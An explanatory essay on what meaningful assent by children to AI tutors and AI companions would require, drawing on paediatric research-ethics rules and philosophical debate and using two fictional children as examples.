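# What meaningful assent by children to AI interaction would require

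## Assent, consent and permission: the terms and where they come from

Assent is a child's own agreement to take part. It is given in addition to a parent's permission and lacks the legal force of an adult's consent. The word got this meaning in medical research. A nine-year-old cannot lawfully consent to a drug trial, but she can understand a fair part of what the doctors plan to do, and she can say yes or no. Since 1983, US researchers with federal health funding have generally had to ask her. Children now talk to AI systems in classrooms, in bedrooms and through toys. Whether anyone should ask for their assent first, and what would make it meaningful, are newer questions, and the debate about assent in research is the obvious place to look for standards.

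This section uses two fictional children as examples. The first, Maya, is nine. Her school has assigned her class an AI reading tutor, which listens to the children read aloud, corrects them and asks them questions about the story. The school district signed a contract with the company that provides the tutor. Maya's mother signed a technology form in September, in a pile with the bus and photo forms. Maya puts on her headphones when the teacher tells the class to.

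Leo is fourteen and talks every evening to an AI companion, a conversational program that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. His has a name, keeps a record of his quarrels with his brother and brings them up again the next night. He found the app himself, tapped "I agree" beneath terms he did not read, and would be furious if his parents deleted it. His parents know he has some sort of AI app but have not asked which.

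The district agreed to a purchase. Maya's mother also agreed, though she might find it hard to say what she agreed to, and nobody asked Maya. Leo agreed as willingly as anyone agrees to use software, but it is hard to know what he thought he was agreeing to. No parent gave permission for him, which US children's privacy law requires only for children under 13.

### Consent, permission, assent, dissent

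Consent, in the strict sense, is a legally valid agreement that a competent person gives for himself or herself, so nobody can consent for anybody else. A person is competent when they can understand, appreciate, reason and choose well enough for the decision to count as their own. A mother who signs a form for her daughter gives parental permission, which is why the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) calls the common label "proxy consent" misleading. Everyday usage and much of the law ignore this distinction, but it is worth keeping because "parental consent" on a sign-up screen suggests that the child's agreement has been settled, when only the parent's has.

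US federal regulations define assent as "a child's affirmative agreement to participate in research" and add that a mere failure to object is not enough. The regulations are issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and apply to research on people that it conducts or funds. In its guidance to researchers, HHS explains that the child must actively show willingness, rather than just follow directions without resisting.

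Neither acquiescence nor silence counts as assent. Maya, with her headphones on, is acquiescing, because she goes along only because an adult told her to. If the school had sent home a note inviting any child who would rather not use the tutor to speak up, and Maya had said nothing, a researcher still could not record that she had assented. Leo came closer to assent because he at least did something, but his tap is weak evidence of anything beyond wanting to get past the screen.

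Dissent is an objection, in words or behaviour, and it takes much less understanding than assent. A child can object to reading aloud to speech recognition software without knowing how it works. According to HHS, where researchers need a child's assent, they cannot enrol a child who says no, even if her parents have said yes. Normally they also cannot enrol a child whose parents have said no, even if she has said yes.

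The same guidance gives an example similar to Maya's classroom, a school study of how children respond to music. Although the risk is minimal, the example involves two separate agreements. HHS suggests that researchers could ask the children first and then send the willing ones home with a request for their parents' permission.

### The National Commission's scheme

The scheme of assent, consent and permission comes from *Research Involving Children* (1977), a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Congress had set up the commission in 1974, with eleven members who were mostly doctors, psychologists, lawyers and ethicists. One of its tasks was to work out what informed consent should require when the subjects are children.

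The Commission decided against excluding children from research, even though they cannot consent to it. It argued that without research, doctors would go on using accepted methods that nobody had validated and that might harm the children they treated. So it looked for conditions that could make up for the missing consent, and assent is only one of them.

Another is an independent committee, the institutional review board (IRB), which must approve research on people before it starts. Under the Commission's scheme, the board checks that the study is sound, that it uses the safest workable procedures, that it protects the family's privacy, and that the researchers have not chosen children because they are poor or easy to recruit. It also sorts the study by risk. The board does all this before anyone enrols a child, so it should never be up to the child to notice that a study is dangerous.

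The baseline is minimal risk, which the Commission defined as the likelihood and severity of harm that healthy children normally meet in daily life or at a routine medical or psychological examination. Routine immunisations, blood samples, and most questionnaires and puzzles qualify. The Commission warned that questions on some topics cause too much anxiety or stress to count as minimal risk. It also considered a study more than minimal risk if the information would go to people or institutions that might use it against the child. By that test, the risk of a conversation about a quarrel at home depends a lot on who receives what the child says.

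Above the baseline, it matters who gains. A direct benefit is a gain to the child taking part, such as a treatment that may work, as opposed to knowledge that helps other children later. The Commission was willing to accept a good deal of risk for the sake of direct benefit, much as doctors and parents do in ordinary care, and very little risk without it. Two of the eleven commissioners dissented from the recommendation that allowed even that little. The four categories survive in the current HHS rules, in roughly this form:

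| Risk to the child | Direct benefit to the child | Main condition | Parental permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Not needed | None beyond the general ones | One parent can be enough |
| More than minimal | Likely enough to hope for | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as the alternatives offer | One parent can be enough |
| A minor increase over minimal | None | The procedures resemble what the child already goes through, and the study promises vital knowledge about the child's own condition | Both parents, as a rule |
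| Anything the board cannot place above | Not needed | The study addresses a serious problem for children, and the Secretary of HHS approves it after expert advice and public comment | Both parents, as a rule |

In every row the board must also see to it that researchers make adequate provision for the child's assent.

### Recommendation 7

In its seventh recommendation, the Commission interpreted that provision to mean that researchers should seek the assent of children capable of giving it, along with their parents' permission. Its commentary put the starting age at seven, on the view that children of that age can generally understand what will happen in a study and roughly why, and can say what they want. Critics disputed this immediately. The Commission set no minimum age for objecting, so a child too young to assent could still refuse. Researchers were to respect the refusal unless the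 study offered an important benefit that the child could not get elsewhere.

It also asked for the same disclosure for assent as for an adult's informed consent, so a nine-year-old was to get all the information an adult would, in suitable language. The federal list of that information, which the Institute of Medicine reprints, covers the study's purpose and length, what will happen, the risks, benefits and alternatives, the confidentiality of records, whom to contact, and the freedom to refuse or stop at any time without penalty.

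The Commission wrote that parents and children should both be free from duress. A board could call for an experienced and perceptive advocate, with no other connection to the research, to sit in on the decision and make sure that the child understood and was choosing freely. Nobody in Maya's classroom has that job, and the person closest to it is her teacher, who also told her to put on the headphones.

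### What the regulations changed

The Commission could only make recommendations. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (DHEW), the forerunner of HHS, published draft rules in *Proposed Regulations on Research Involving Children* (1978), and HHS published the final rules in *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (1983).

Most of the scheme was adopted unchanged, but the fixed age of seven was dropped. The great majority of those who commented on that age opposed it, and DHEW left the matter to the boards while it asked for more evidence. The current rule sets no age and has each board consider the "ages, maturity, and psychological state" of the children, either for a whole study at once or child by child. The Institute of Medicine committee reported that, in its experience, most boards still want researchers to seek assent from children over the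 age of six or seven.

DHEW also dropped the explicit right to object, because it considered asking for assent a "more appropriate, consistent and positive approach". This changes little for a child whom the board judges capable of assent, since the researchers cannot enrol her without it. But the Commission would have let a four-year-old refuse even if the board judged him incapable of assent, and the federal rules contain no such provision.

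HHS also narrowed the advocate's role to research on children who are wards of the state, in the two riskier categories that need no direct benefit. Its current guidance adjusts disclosure to how much the child can understand. Adolescents who understand about as well as adults should be told about as much as adults are. With younger children, researchers may concentrate on accurately describing what taking part will be like, including how long it takes and whether it hurts. Under this guidance, Leo should probably get the full account, and Maya at least an accurate description of the experience.

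Surveys and interviews with adults were largely exempt from the regulations, but in the 1983 rule HHS refused to extend the exemption to children. It reasoned that a child answering an investigator's questions on sensitive issues may not recognise that the answers could damage the child or someone else. HHS had researchers with questionnaires in mind, but its concern also bears on Leo, who talks about sensitive issues with a product every night.

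### Definitions elsewhere

International guidelines define assent less consistently. Cheah and Parker (2014), in *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings*, found guidelines that equate it with "knowing agreement", "active agreement" or "acquiescence", the last of which HHS excludes. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, directs physicians to seek assent from anyone capable of giving it and to respect dissent. But the guidelines leave dissent undefined, as Cheah and Parker complain, so they don't distinguish a child who simply does not want another injection from one too young to understand what the study is for.

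Their own proposal is that competent children should consent for themselves, and that for other children assent should mean involving the child as far as maturity and culture allow, without asking for the child's permission to go ahead. Assent in this sense is much weaker, because Maya's teacher could involve her by patiently explaining the tutor and answering her questions without giving her any say in whether she used it.

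Tait and Geisser (2017), in *Development of a consensus operational definition of child assent for research*, sought agreement on a definition by sending successive drafts to a panel of paediatric researchers, ethicists, board members, lawyers and parents. By the last round, 14 of the 18 remaining panellists accepted one. It says researchers should give the child information that suits her, covering why they are asking her and how the procedures might feel. She should understand that she can decline or withdraw at any time, and agree explicitly, without undue influence.

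Two requirements were dropped during drafting. One was that the child's decision be reasonable and rational, which panellists thought too high a standard for children. The other was freedom from "any outside influence". Panellists objected that parents influence their children all the time and that this is not inherently bad. The panel was thinking about clinics, however. Asked by Tait and Geisser to divide 100 points among the things a child of 7 to 11 should hear about a study that offers no treatment, panellists gave an average of 23 points to what will be done and less than one to the confidentiality of the child's information. Those priorities would need to be reconsidered for an AI tutor that processes a child's voice all year.

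### The AI products at issue

Four kinds of product matter here. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions on anything. AI tutors teach or help with schoolwork. AI companions are for company. In Children and Screens' *AI Companions and Kids* (2025), a webinar for parents, the psychologist Michael Robb of the nonprofit Common Sense Media described them as programs that remember conversations, adapt to individual personalities and appear empathetic. AI toys put a conversational system inside a doll or stuffed animal, so a child may use one before she can read.

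Different uses of AI overlap. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of US teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and its examples of chatbots were ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai, none of them a dedicated tutor. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a fifteen-year-old in Texas who has general assistants set him practice questions and who, panicking over a chemistry test, also kept asking one of them, ChatGPT, whether he would be OK. Any agreement he or his parents gave to homework help would hardly have covered asking for reassurance.

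The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but in a nationally representative US survey of 1,211 young people, 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026).

Figures for companionship are much less reliable. Robb's 2025 survey found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that 11% of 8-to-17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Age and country explain some of the gap, but the wording of the question probably explains a lot of it, so a single number for children with AI friends would be misleading. Ofcom also noted that many children did not seem to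 tell one kind of AI tool from another, which makes it even harder to say what they have agreed to.

The research debate offers four standards for judging cases like Maya's and Leo's: age (whether the child is old enough for the question to make sense), comprehension (what she understood when she answered), dissent (what happens if she says no) and continuing agreement (whether a yes given in September still holds in March).

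## Why ask a child who cannot consent

How strictly to apply these standards depends on why adults ask for a child's agreement. A nine-year-old's yes has no legal force, and her mother has already given permission, so researchers need another reason to ask. If they want to respect her decision, she has to be able to make one, but if they want to avoid hurting her, she only has to be able to let them know that she is unhappy.

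Most of the debate has been about nonbeneficial research, which offers the child no direct benefit, such as taking blood from healthy children to learn what a normal result looks like. When a child is sick, adults may decide based on the hope of a cure before they consider her opinion. A healthy child has nothing to gain from the blood test, so it is easier to see how much her opinion matters.

### Choice for some, protection for all

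In 2003 the bioethicists David Wendler and Seema Shah proposed to settle which children should have a say by going back to two principles, respect for autonomy and the duty not to do harm. Wendler (2006), in *Assent in paediatric research*, later defended much the same position. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers should leave a decision to the person it concerns, if that person understands enough to make it.
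2. A child understands a study that does nothing for her only if she grasps what research is, what a risk is and what it means to do something for the sake of others.
3. Most children cannot grasp all of this until they are about fourteen.
4. So respect for autonomy gives researchers no reason to offer younger children the choice.
5. Researchers should also avoid harming children, and taking part harms a child who finds it distressing, however little she understands.
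6. So researchers should heed the dissent of every child, whatever her age.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a child must grasp the ideas of research, risk and altruism. The healthy child whose blood the researchers want knows doctors and nurses as people who do things to her for her own good. Unless she sees that these ones are trying to find something out, she will assume that the needle is for her benefit. Adults make this mistake too, and Spriggs (2023), in *Children and bioethics*, calls it a widely recognised misconception. Without an idea of risk, she cannot agree to things that might happen, only to those that will. And since the study does nothing for her, she needs an idea of altruism to see why she would put up with the needle.

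At least five published replies attacked the altruism requirement, as Kantin notes in *Giving Children a Say without Giving Them a Choice* (2019), one of them titled *What's Altruism Got to Do with It?* Wendler and Shah answered that a child only has to have the concept of altruism, not be moved by it. That accounts for adults who volunteer for the money, but it still asks a lot of a child, and it leaves out burdens that a nine-year-old can understand, such as missing school. Clinical Research News' *When Kids Can Assent To Trial Participation, It Gets Complicated* (2022) quotes a woman named Gibbs who joined a trial as an adolescent. She missed a lot of school and her parents had to take time off work, which she thinks people tend not to appreciate when they agree to take part.

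On this argument, a child must understand the study for a yes to count, which puts the age for assent at about twice the National Commission's seven. Leo would just qualify and Maya would not. A refusal counts at any age because it is a sign of distress, which is bad for any child. Waligora, Różyńska and Piasecki (2015), in *Child's objection to non-beneficial research*, likewise base the duty to heed a distressed child on the principle of avoiding harm. They contrast this with rules such as the Declaration of Helsinki, which, read literally, protect only the refusals of children who could also have assented.

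Wendler and Shah did not think anyone should ask younger children whether they want to be in a study. They still wanted researchers to explain the study in terms suited to the child's age, make the visit as pleasant as they could, and let the child make small decisions, such as what to wear, which lift to take or which task to do first.

### Dora

Kantin agrees with them about the choice but thinks they ask for too little protection. The children in question cannot understand enough about a study to choose autonomously, but they understand enough to have opinions about taking part and to express them. Dora, an invented eight-year-old, will serve as an example.

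Part of the reason not to let Dora choose comes from the philosophy of action, where the standard reference is Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). An act can be described in many ways, and a person does it intentionally only under the descriptions she is aware of. Someone who takes her neighbour's coat from a party by mistake means to take a coat but doesn't mean to take her neighbour's, so it would be wrong to conclude that she thinks little of her neighbour's property.

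Suppose Dora's study needs a blood sample and she says yes. She may be agreeing to please the friendly nurse or to get a sticker. She is not agreeing to run a small risk so that doctors can learn something useful to other children, because that idea has not occurred to her. Her yes is therefore no evidence that she cares about helping those children or thinks the risk worth taking. People usually honour a choice because it lets someone's own values direct her life, and Dora's yes cannot do that if she never considered the study's risk and purpose in light of her values.

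Jeffrey Botkin objected to Wendler and Shah that adults often agree to things they barely understand, yet nobody takes the decision away from them. Spriggs reports a view that offers a possible reply, which is that society lets adults decide badly because they are fully responsible for themselves and for what follows. An adult's right to choose does not depend on how well she understood a particular form. A child has no such general right, so her choice needs some other support.

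I would be too quick, though, to say that Dora's yes expresses nothing at all.

Dora understands that someone will put a needle in her arm. *Why children's research assent matters* (Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tait and Geisser thought a basic grasp of how a study may affect oneself was enough for meaningful assent. The strength of Kantin's argument therefore depends on the study. Dora knows most of what she is agreeing to if the study involves little more than the needle, but very little of it if the important part happens out of her sight.

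A choice can also be a burden, and Kantin cites the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's essay *Is More Choice Better than Less?* Once the nurse has asked Dora to decide, she can worry about deciding wrongly. She may feel that she let the nurse down if she says no, or that she brought the pain on herself if she says yes and it hurts. If her parents can overrule her, Kantin argues, it is unclear that she had a meaningful choice, and adults who tell a child that she can choose and then ignore her answer damage her trust.

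But Kantin does not think waiting for a child to object is enough. An eight-year-old may be too shy to speak up, or may not know that she is allowed to object, and the needle may be in by the time her distress shows. Kantin therefore wants investigators to obtain affirmation of non-dissent, which means checking that the child has no objection, without offering her the decision. Instead of "Would you like to be in our study?", the nurse might say, "We're going to take a little blood from your arm with a needle. Is there anything about that you don't like?" A child can object to something that has not happened yet. But her objection must be about the study, so a one-year-old who cries all the time is not necessarily dissenting when she cries during a procedure.

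Asking children also reveals concerns that adults would not have guessed. Cheah and Parker give the example of a child who does not want to miss school for follow-up visits, which the parent who signed the form may not know.

This is close to Wilkinson's (2012) suggestion, in *Dissent about assent in paediatric research*, that assent might usefully be understood as non-dissent. In practice, Kantin's check differs little from a choice. If the nurse stops whenever Dora objects, Dora can end her part in the study, which is most of what a choice would have given her. The difference is that Kantin's check spares her responsibility for the decision. The check also helps a very obedient child less, because she will tell the nurse she doesn't mind for the same reason she would have said yes, so the nurse still has to watch her face for signs that she does mind.

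### Is assent incoherent?

Paul Baines, a children's intensive care doctor, rejected the idea of assent in his 2011 article *Assent for children's participation in research is incoherent and wrong*. According to Wilkinson's summary, Baines objected that existing descriptions of assent are inadequate and contradict one another, and that the guidelines never give a clear reason for requiring it.

Researchers ask for a child's assent because she is not competent to consent. This raises the question of what her agreement is worth if she is not competent to decide, and why researchers don't ask for her consent if she is. Cheah and Parker raise much the same question and add one about authority. If the child's refusal can override her parents' consent, they have not really consented on her behalf, but if their refusal can override her agreement, her agreement had no power to begin with.

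The puzzle about authority seems easier to solve. Some bank accounts require two signatures on every cheque, so either signatory can block a payment but neither can make one alone. Requiring both the parents' permission and the child's assent is coherent in the same way. It seems strange only to someone who mistakes the parents' permission for the child's own consent.

It is harder to say what an incompetent child's agreement is worth. In *Assent is not consent* (2012), Sibley, Sheehan and Pollard replied to Baines that his arguments were incomplete or misguided and that assent is a proper way to engage with a child about research. Sibley, Pollard and colleagues defend assent at greater length in *Developing a new justification for assent* (2016), but they reject the popular idea that it respects a child's developing autonomy. They point out that a child who is "competent to assent" has failed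 the test for consent and then passed an easier test that somebody set up afterwards. They also do not see what partial respect for a partly autonomous decision could be. They argue that adults should fully respect any decision a child makes autonomously, and ask for her consent, and that adults who can overrule her decision are not respecting it at all.

Sibley and colleagues argue that a child has moral worth whether or not she is autonomous. Adults who settle something about her life without a word to her treat her a little like an object. So researchers should involve her by listening to what she thinks and taking it into account. On this view, the value lies in seeking her opinion, whatever it turns out to be. They write "assent*" to remind readers that they mean this process rather than the child's agreement.

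This avoids the puzzle, but the child's answer no longer decides anything. On this view, it may sometimes be right to keep trying to persuade a child who flatly refuses when her parents badly want her to take part. This view also understates the power children have now. Where the US rules require a child's assent, her refusal is final, so at least one of her decisions is fully respected.

Spriggs has a simpler reply. Parental permission protects the child, while assent shows respect for her as a person, so assent does not have to meet the standards of consent. Spriggs also draws on Mark Navin and Jason Wasserman, who argue that a child's preferences about treatment always carry some moral weight, even when they are not decisive. A doctor who rightly treats a child against her wishes still owes her an apology or an expression of regret. Similarly, a four-year-old's protest does not decide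 whether her parent takes a splinter out of her foot, but it would be wrong for the parent to carry on as if she had said nothing. Ordinary life with children gives little reason to accept the assumption behind Baines's question, that agreement is worthless unless it authorises something.

The expectations adults give a child matter. *Anything Goes?* (Birchley, 2023) reports the suggestion that pretending to consult someone may be worse than not consulting them at all. Adults who want a child's opinion but intend to make the decision themselves should tell her so.

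### Autonomy with help

Wendler, Shah, Kantin and Sibley all treat autonomy as something a child either has or lacks for a given decision. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues, who write about children with cancer, think this misses most of what matters, and they look at autonomy in three ways.

As a right, assent protects a child from interference. Adults should respect her wishes wherever they reasonably can, even if she does not understand every aspect of the decision. She also has the right to leave the decision to her parents, which is different from adults leaving her out, provided that she really could have taken part. This partly answers Kantin's worry about burdens, since a child does not have to decide if she would rather not.

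Autonomy is a value that adults should promote, which takes more than standing back and letting the child choose. Researchers should give her the information in steps, repeat the main points and use the teach-back method, in which she explains the study in her own words so that they can correct any misunderstandings. They should presume that she has some capacity to take part, and use any test of that capacity to decide how to involve her, not whether to.

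Finally, autonomy is relational, meaning that a child's ability to decide depends on the people around her. The paper borrows the term "scaffolding" from Wilkinson and Levy for support that lets someone make a decision they could not have made alone. A nurse the child trusts, for example, can help her work out what she thinks. But the same relationships can get in the way when a child goes along with a study because her parents or doctors expect it. The paper suggests that a researcher should sometimes talk to her without her parents there.

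If this is right, it weakens Wendler and Shah's claim about age. Ten-year-olds may fail to understand a study partly because it was explained badly. It weakens Kantin's argument less, because that argument applies to any child who still cannot understand after all the help anyone can give.

Norberg Wieslander and colleagues argue that children who face a relapse or a poor prognosis should have more authority, because otherwise adults will shut them out of the decisions that matter most to them. Many people think the opposite, that a riskier decision requires more maturity before a child can share in it. The argument is persuasive for a child who has lived with cancer for years and knows what another round of treatment is like, but less so for a child who faces a serious risk she has never come across.

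The paper is not quite consistent on refusals. It holds that researchers should always respect a child's dissent, yet it also allows that overriding a refusal may be justifiable, for instance when the study aims to preserve her ability to think and decide later. Scaffolding is also difficult in practice, because the adult who helps the child decide is often the one who would like her to say yes, and an observer can find it hard to tell whether the adult is helping her or steering her.

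### Does choosing teach a child to choose?

Another reason to ask children is that people learn to make decisions by making them, so a child who takes part in this one should make better ones later. Sibley and colleagues compare decision-making to other skills, which a student has to try, and sometimes fail at, while someone keeps her safe. Waligora and colleagues apply the idea to refusals and suggest that children learn to choose autonomously by having the opportunity to object.

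Sibley and colleagues say that parents are the child's main teachers, and that researchers should fit in with the way they bring up their child. They also see that teaching cannot be the only reason to involve a child. If parents said that their daughter was not ready to take part in the discussion, a researcher might still feel that she ought to hear about what would happen to her. Because that feeling has nothing to do with teaching, Sibley and colleagues turn to the child's moral worth to explain it.

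Spriggs welcomes the lesson in decision-making as a side effect of ordinary medical care but thinks it is misplaced in research. Experimental procedures that a child does not need are an odd place to practise making decisions, and families can find less fraught ones. Wendler and Shah similarly point out that children get to make many other choices. Birchley also objects that adults will use a decision for teaching only when they are certain that the child's answer does not matter, which leaves it unclear what the child learns.

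The evidence also doesn't show that involving children makes them better at deciding. Sibley and colleagues cite reports that children felt more valued and less anxious when doctors involved them in decisions about treatment, and that some felt distressed and angry when doctors left them out. Those are good reasons to involve children, but they don't measure how well children decide. A single blood test also seems a poor way to learn to decide, because the child will probably never find out whether she chose well.

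### What Maya's school would have to do

If Maya's school owes her what a careful researcher would, what it should do about the reading tutor depends greatly on which of these arguments it accepts.

Wendler and Shah would say that Maya is too young to make this choice and that adults may make it for her. They would also say her teacher should explain the tutor, let her pick the story and where to sit, and take her off it if she becomes upset and stays upset. But their argument is about activities that don't benefit the child. A reading tutor is supposed to help Maya, so a school could reasonably have her continue despite ordinary grumbling.

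Kantin would add a conversation before the first session. The teacher would tell Maya, ideally out of the other children's hearing, that the program will listen to her voice and correct her mistakes, and ask whether anything about that bothers her. Maya might say that she does not mind the tutor but hates the thought of her friends hearing her get words wrong. Her mother's technology form could not have revealed this, and a teacher can do something about it.

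A school that sided with Baines would stop seeking Maya's assent and focus on her mother's permission. Sibley and colleagues would have the teacher ask Maya what she thinks and ask her mother how Maya takes part in decisions at home. The adults would consider Maya's answer but would not have to follow it.

Norberg Wieslander and colleagues would ask for the most work. Someone Maya trusts, who will not mind what she answers, would explain the tutor a bit at a time and have her explain it back. That person would raise the subject again later in the year, and Maya could always say she would rather her mother decided.

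If the aim is to teach Maya to decide, the school should give her a decision that is really hers. She could try the tutor for two weeks, read to a classroom helper for two more, and then pick. Spriggs's objection is weaker here than in a hospital, because teaching is what a school is for and a wrong choice does little harm. But choosing her own library book might teach Maya just as much, so this argument does not show that her choice has to be about the tutor.

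A school cannot give Maya the decision and also spare her the burden of it, nor can it honour a lasting refusal and go on persuading her. Birchley worries that, with so many justifications available, people will choose whichever one suits them. For a busy school, the most convenient procedure would probably be an "I agree" button on Maya's tablet. The button would give her a choice that Wendler, Shah and Kantin think she should not have, and nobody would be there to listen if she had something to say.

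## Whether rules made for research apply to using AI

Maya's school wants her to read better. It is not doing research, which the federal definition that the University of Portland gives its staff in *Research* describes as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Leo's companion is a commercial product that he went looking for himself. Anyone who wants adults to seek assent from either child has to explain why rules written for medical studies should apply to these uses of AI.

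The best explanation for seeking a child's assent to research is that research, unlike the rest of her life, exposes her to effects that the adults responsible cannot fully predict, at least partly for other people's benefit. Adults who do that to a child owe her a say. AI products also have uncertain effects on children, and the companies behind them may learn from children's conversations and test new versions on them, which benefits the companies and their other customers. So a child should have a say there too, at least about what the companies do for others' benefit.

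### Uncertain effects

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental in this sense, unlike a bridge of a familiar design. In his view, introducing such a technology amounts to a social experiment, even if no one planned one.

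AI tutors probably still count as experimental. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the learning company Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a maths tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Human tutors read every message the model drafted before a pupil saw it, and approved about three quarters with at most a character or two changed. Pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time after a session with the supervised model, against 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. This is encouraging, but the plausible range for the difference runs from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in the model's. The trial lasted only seven weeks, and the team notes that AI tutors without suitable safeguards harmed learning in other studies. Maya will use her tutor for a whole school year, with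 no one checking its messages first.

Less is known about AI companions. Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker (2026), in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, describe the research as limited and rely partly on case reports and journalists' investigations to describe the risks that have emerged so far.

Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to require a child's assent, though. Nobody can predict how a new school or a baby brother will affect her either, and parents do not need her assent to those. The case for assent depends much more on whether someone is exposing her to the uncertainty for their own purposes.

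### Whose purposes

Companies that run chatbots often do A/B tests, in which they give a new version to randomly chosen users and compare them with users who still have the old one. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used groups of 10,000 new daily users of the Chai app to test a way of making chatbots more engaging. The method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

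*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of work at Meta, on the AI characters people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, the company released eight new versions and tested each for a week, typically on a tenth of its traffic. It measured how regularly people used the characters and how heavily active users used them. Seven of the eight versions did better than the one before, and the best raised usage among active users by 19.4%.

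The company also trained the models on users' conversations. It ran automatic checks meant to remove anything that could identify a person, and then paid annotators read some of the conversations and judged the replies. Another model learned to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes, and its predictions helped select training examples.

If Leo's app works like this, the company assigns him a version at random, measures what he does, and uses what it learns in the next version. That makes him very close to a research subject. A reply within ten minutes is poor evidence that Leo benefits too, although the company could argue that people come back to things they like. He might write back quickly because the conversation is helping him or because he finds it hard to stop, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

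US research rules mostly do not cover such tests. In 2014, the journal *PNAS* published an experiment in which Facebook had altered people's news feeds to see whether emotions spread between users. In a statement reprinted by Retraction Watch, the journal's editors later expressed concern about consent, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with people. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014), there had been proposals over the previous two decades to extend the policy to all research on people, but the prevailing view was that this would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce. This view explains the gap in the law, but it does not show that the people in the experiment had no claim to know about it.

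Leo may have agreed by using the app. People often consent without saying so, as when a patient walks into a surgery with a sore throat and expects the doctor to look at it. Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study: Deontological Ethics in NLP*, accept that ordinary life depends on implied consent, but they warn that it can fail when nobody has informed the person and what happens differs from what they could reasonably expect. Leo expects the app to answer him, but he has less reason to expect a stranger to read what he wrote about last night's quarrel with his brother and rate the app's answer.

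Asking a child to assent to every test would be silly. Nobody's assent is needed to test whether a button should be blue or green. Testing a version of the AI designed to keep the child talking longer is more serious, because it affects something the child might care about in a way the child can't notice.

A provider can also let people use a product without taking part in research on it, though a company that wants everyone's data may not like this arrangement. In the university study *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), cybersecurity students could use an AI tutor whether or not they joined the research. The researchers asked for consent before the students began and again after the final survey, gave the same extra credit to those who refused, and used a service with model training switched off.

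### Schools, books and television

Parents choose a child's school, and teachers choose her books. Few people think these choices need her assent, even though a bad school can do far more damage than a blood test. They are supposed to benefit her, and so is an AI reading tutor.

Medical care is also for the child's own good, and doctors still seek assent to it. The duty to ask becomes stronger as a child matures, according to the American Medical Association's *Pediatric decision making*, part of its code of ethics. The association also tells doctors and parents to respect a refusal unless immediate treatment is essential to save the child's life or prevent serious, irreversible harm.

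Taken literally, that would let a four-year-old refuse a routine vaccination. Spriggs argues, more realistically, that young children constantly object to things doctors are right to do anyway, and that an adolescent's deliberate objection counts for more than an infant's crying. *Pediatric Assent in Clinical Practice* (2024), a review of 29 articles, found wide agreement that assent to treatment is morally valuable, but considerable disagreement about what it means and why doctors should seek it.

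The steps a doctor should take are clearer. *A Framework for Evaluating a Minor's Involvement in Medical Decision Making* (Snyder and Nelson, 2018) sets out four that the American Academy of Pediatrics has recommended since 1995. The doctor helps the child understand her condition, tells her what to expect, assesses what she has understood and whether anyone is putting undue pressure on her, and asks whether she is willing. If she will be treated whatever she answers, the doctor should tell her so.

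So there is still reason to involve a child when she is expected to benefit, though her refusal is less decisive. The research rules and ordinary care differ most on this point. In research, a board can waive assent when a study offers a child an important benefit that she cannot get any other way. Snyder and Nelson point out that this waiver does not carry over to ordinary care, where the treatment is available outside a study. It would not apply to Maya's tutoring software either, because she can learn to read with a teacher, a classroom helper or her mother.

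The medical comparison is limited because an operation invades a child's body and a reading lesson does not. This may be why doctors ask for a child's assent and teachers mostly don't. But Maya's tutor is more than a new kind of textbook, because it records her voice and the company that makes it can change it halfway through the year. Otherwise, the school could probably treat it like a textbook.

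It also matters whether the people offering the benefit want the same thing as the child. Spriggs notes that doctors and patients share a goal, while researchers have a competing interest in completing the study. The company behind Maya's tutor wants the district to renew its contract, which is more likely if the children learn to read, so its interests overlap quite a lot with hers. A company that earns more when Leo talks to its AI companion for longer is more like the researcher, and he has no teacher there to notice if its interests conflict with his.

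### No board behind the question

Before a researcher asks a child for assent, an institutional review board has ruled out the studies that no child should be in. No similar review is required before a child uses an AI companion, and no parent gave permission for Leo to use his. His own agreement would have to replace both safeguards, and no researcher would be allowed to rely on a fourteen-year-old's agreement in that way.

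Pupils in the LearnLM trial had much more protection. A Google DeepMind ethics committee approved the plan, although DeepMind's parent company made the model. Each pupil gave what the team calls informed consent, after hearing that tutors might use AI. The trial then randomly assigned some of them written hints instead of a tutor, and those pupils did worse on the next topic, at 56.2%. Pupils were therefore agreeing to something that could affect their learning. It is still odd that pupils get an ethics review and a choice when experts check every message, but may get neither when a school buys an AI tutor and nobody checks its messages.

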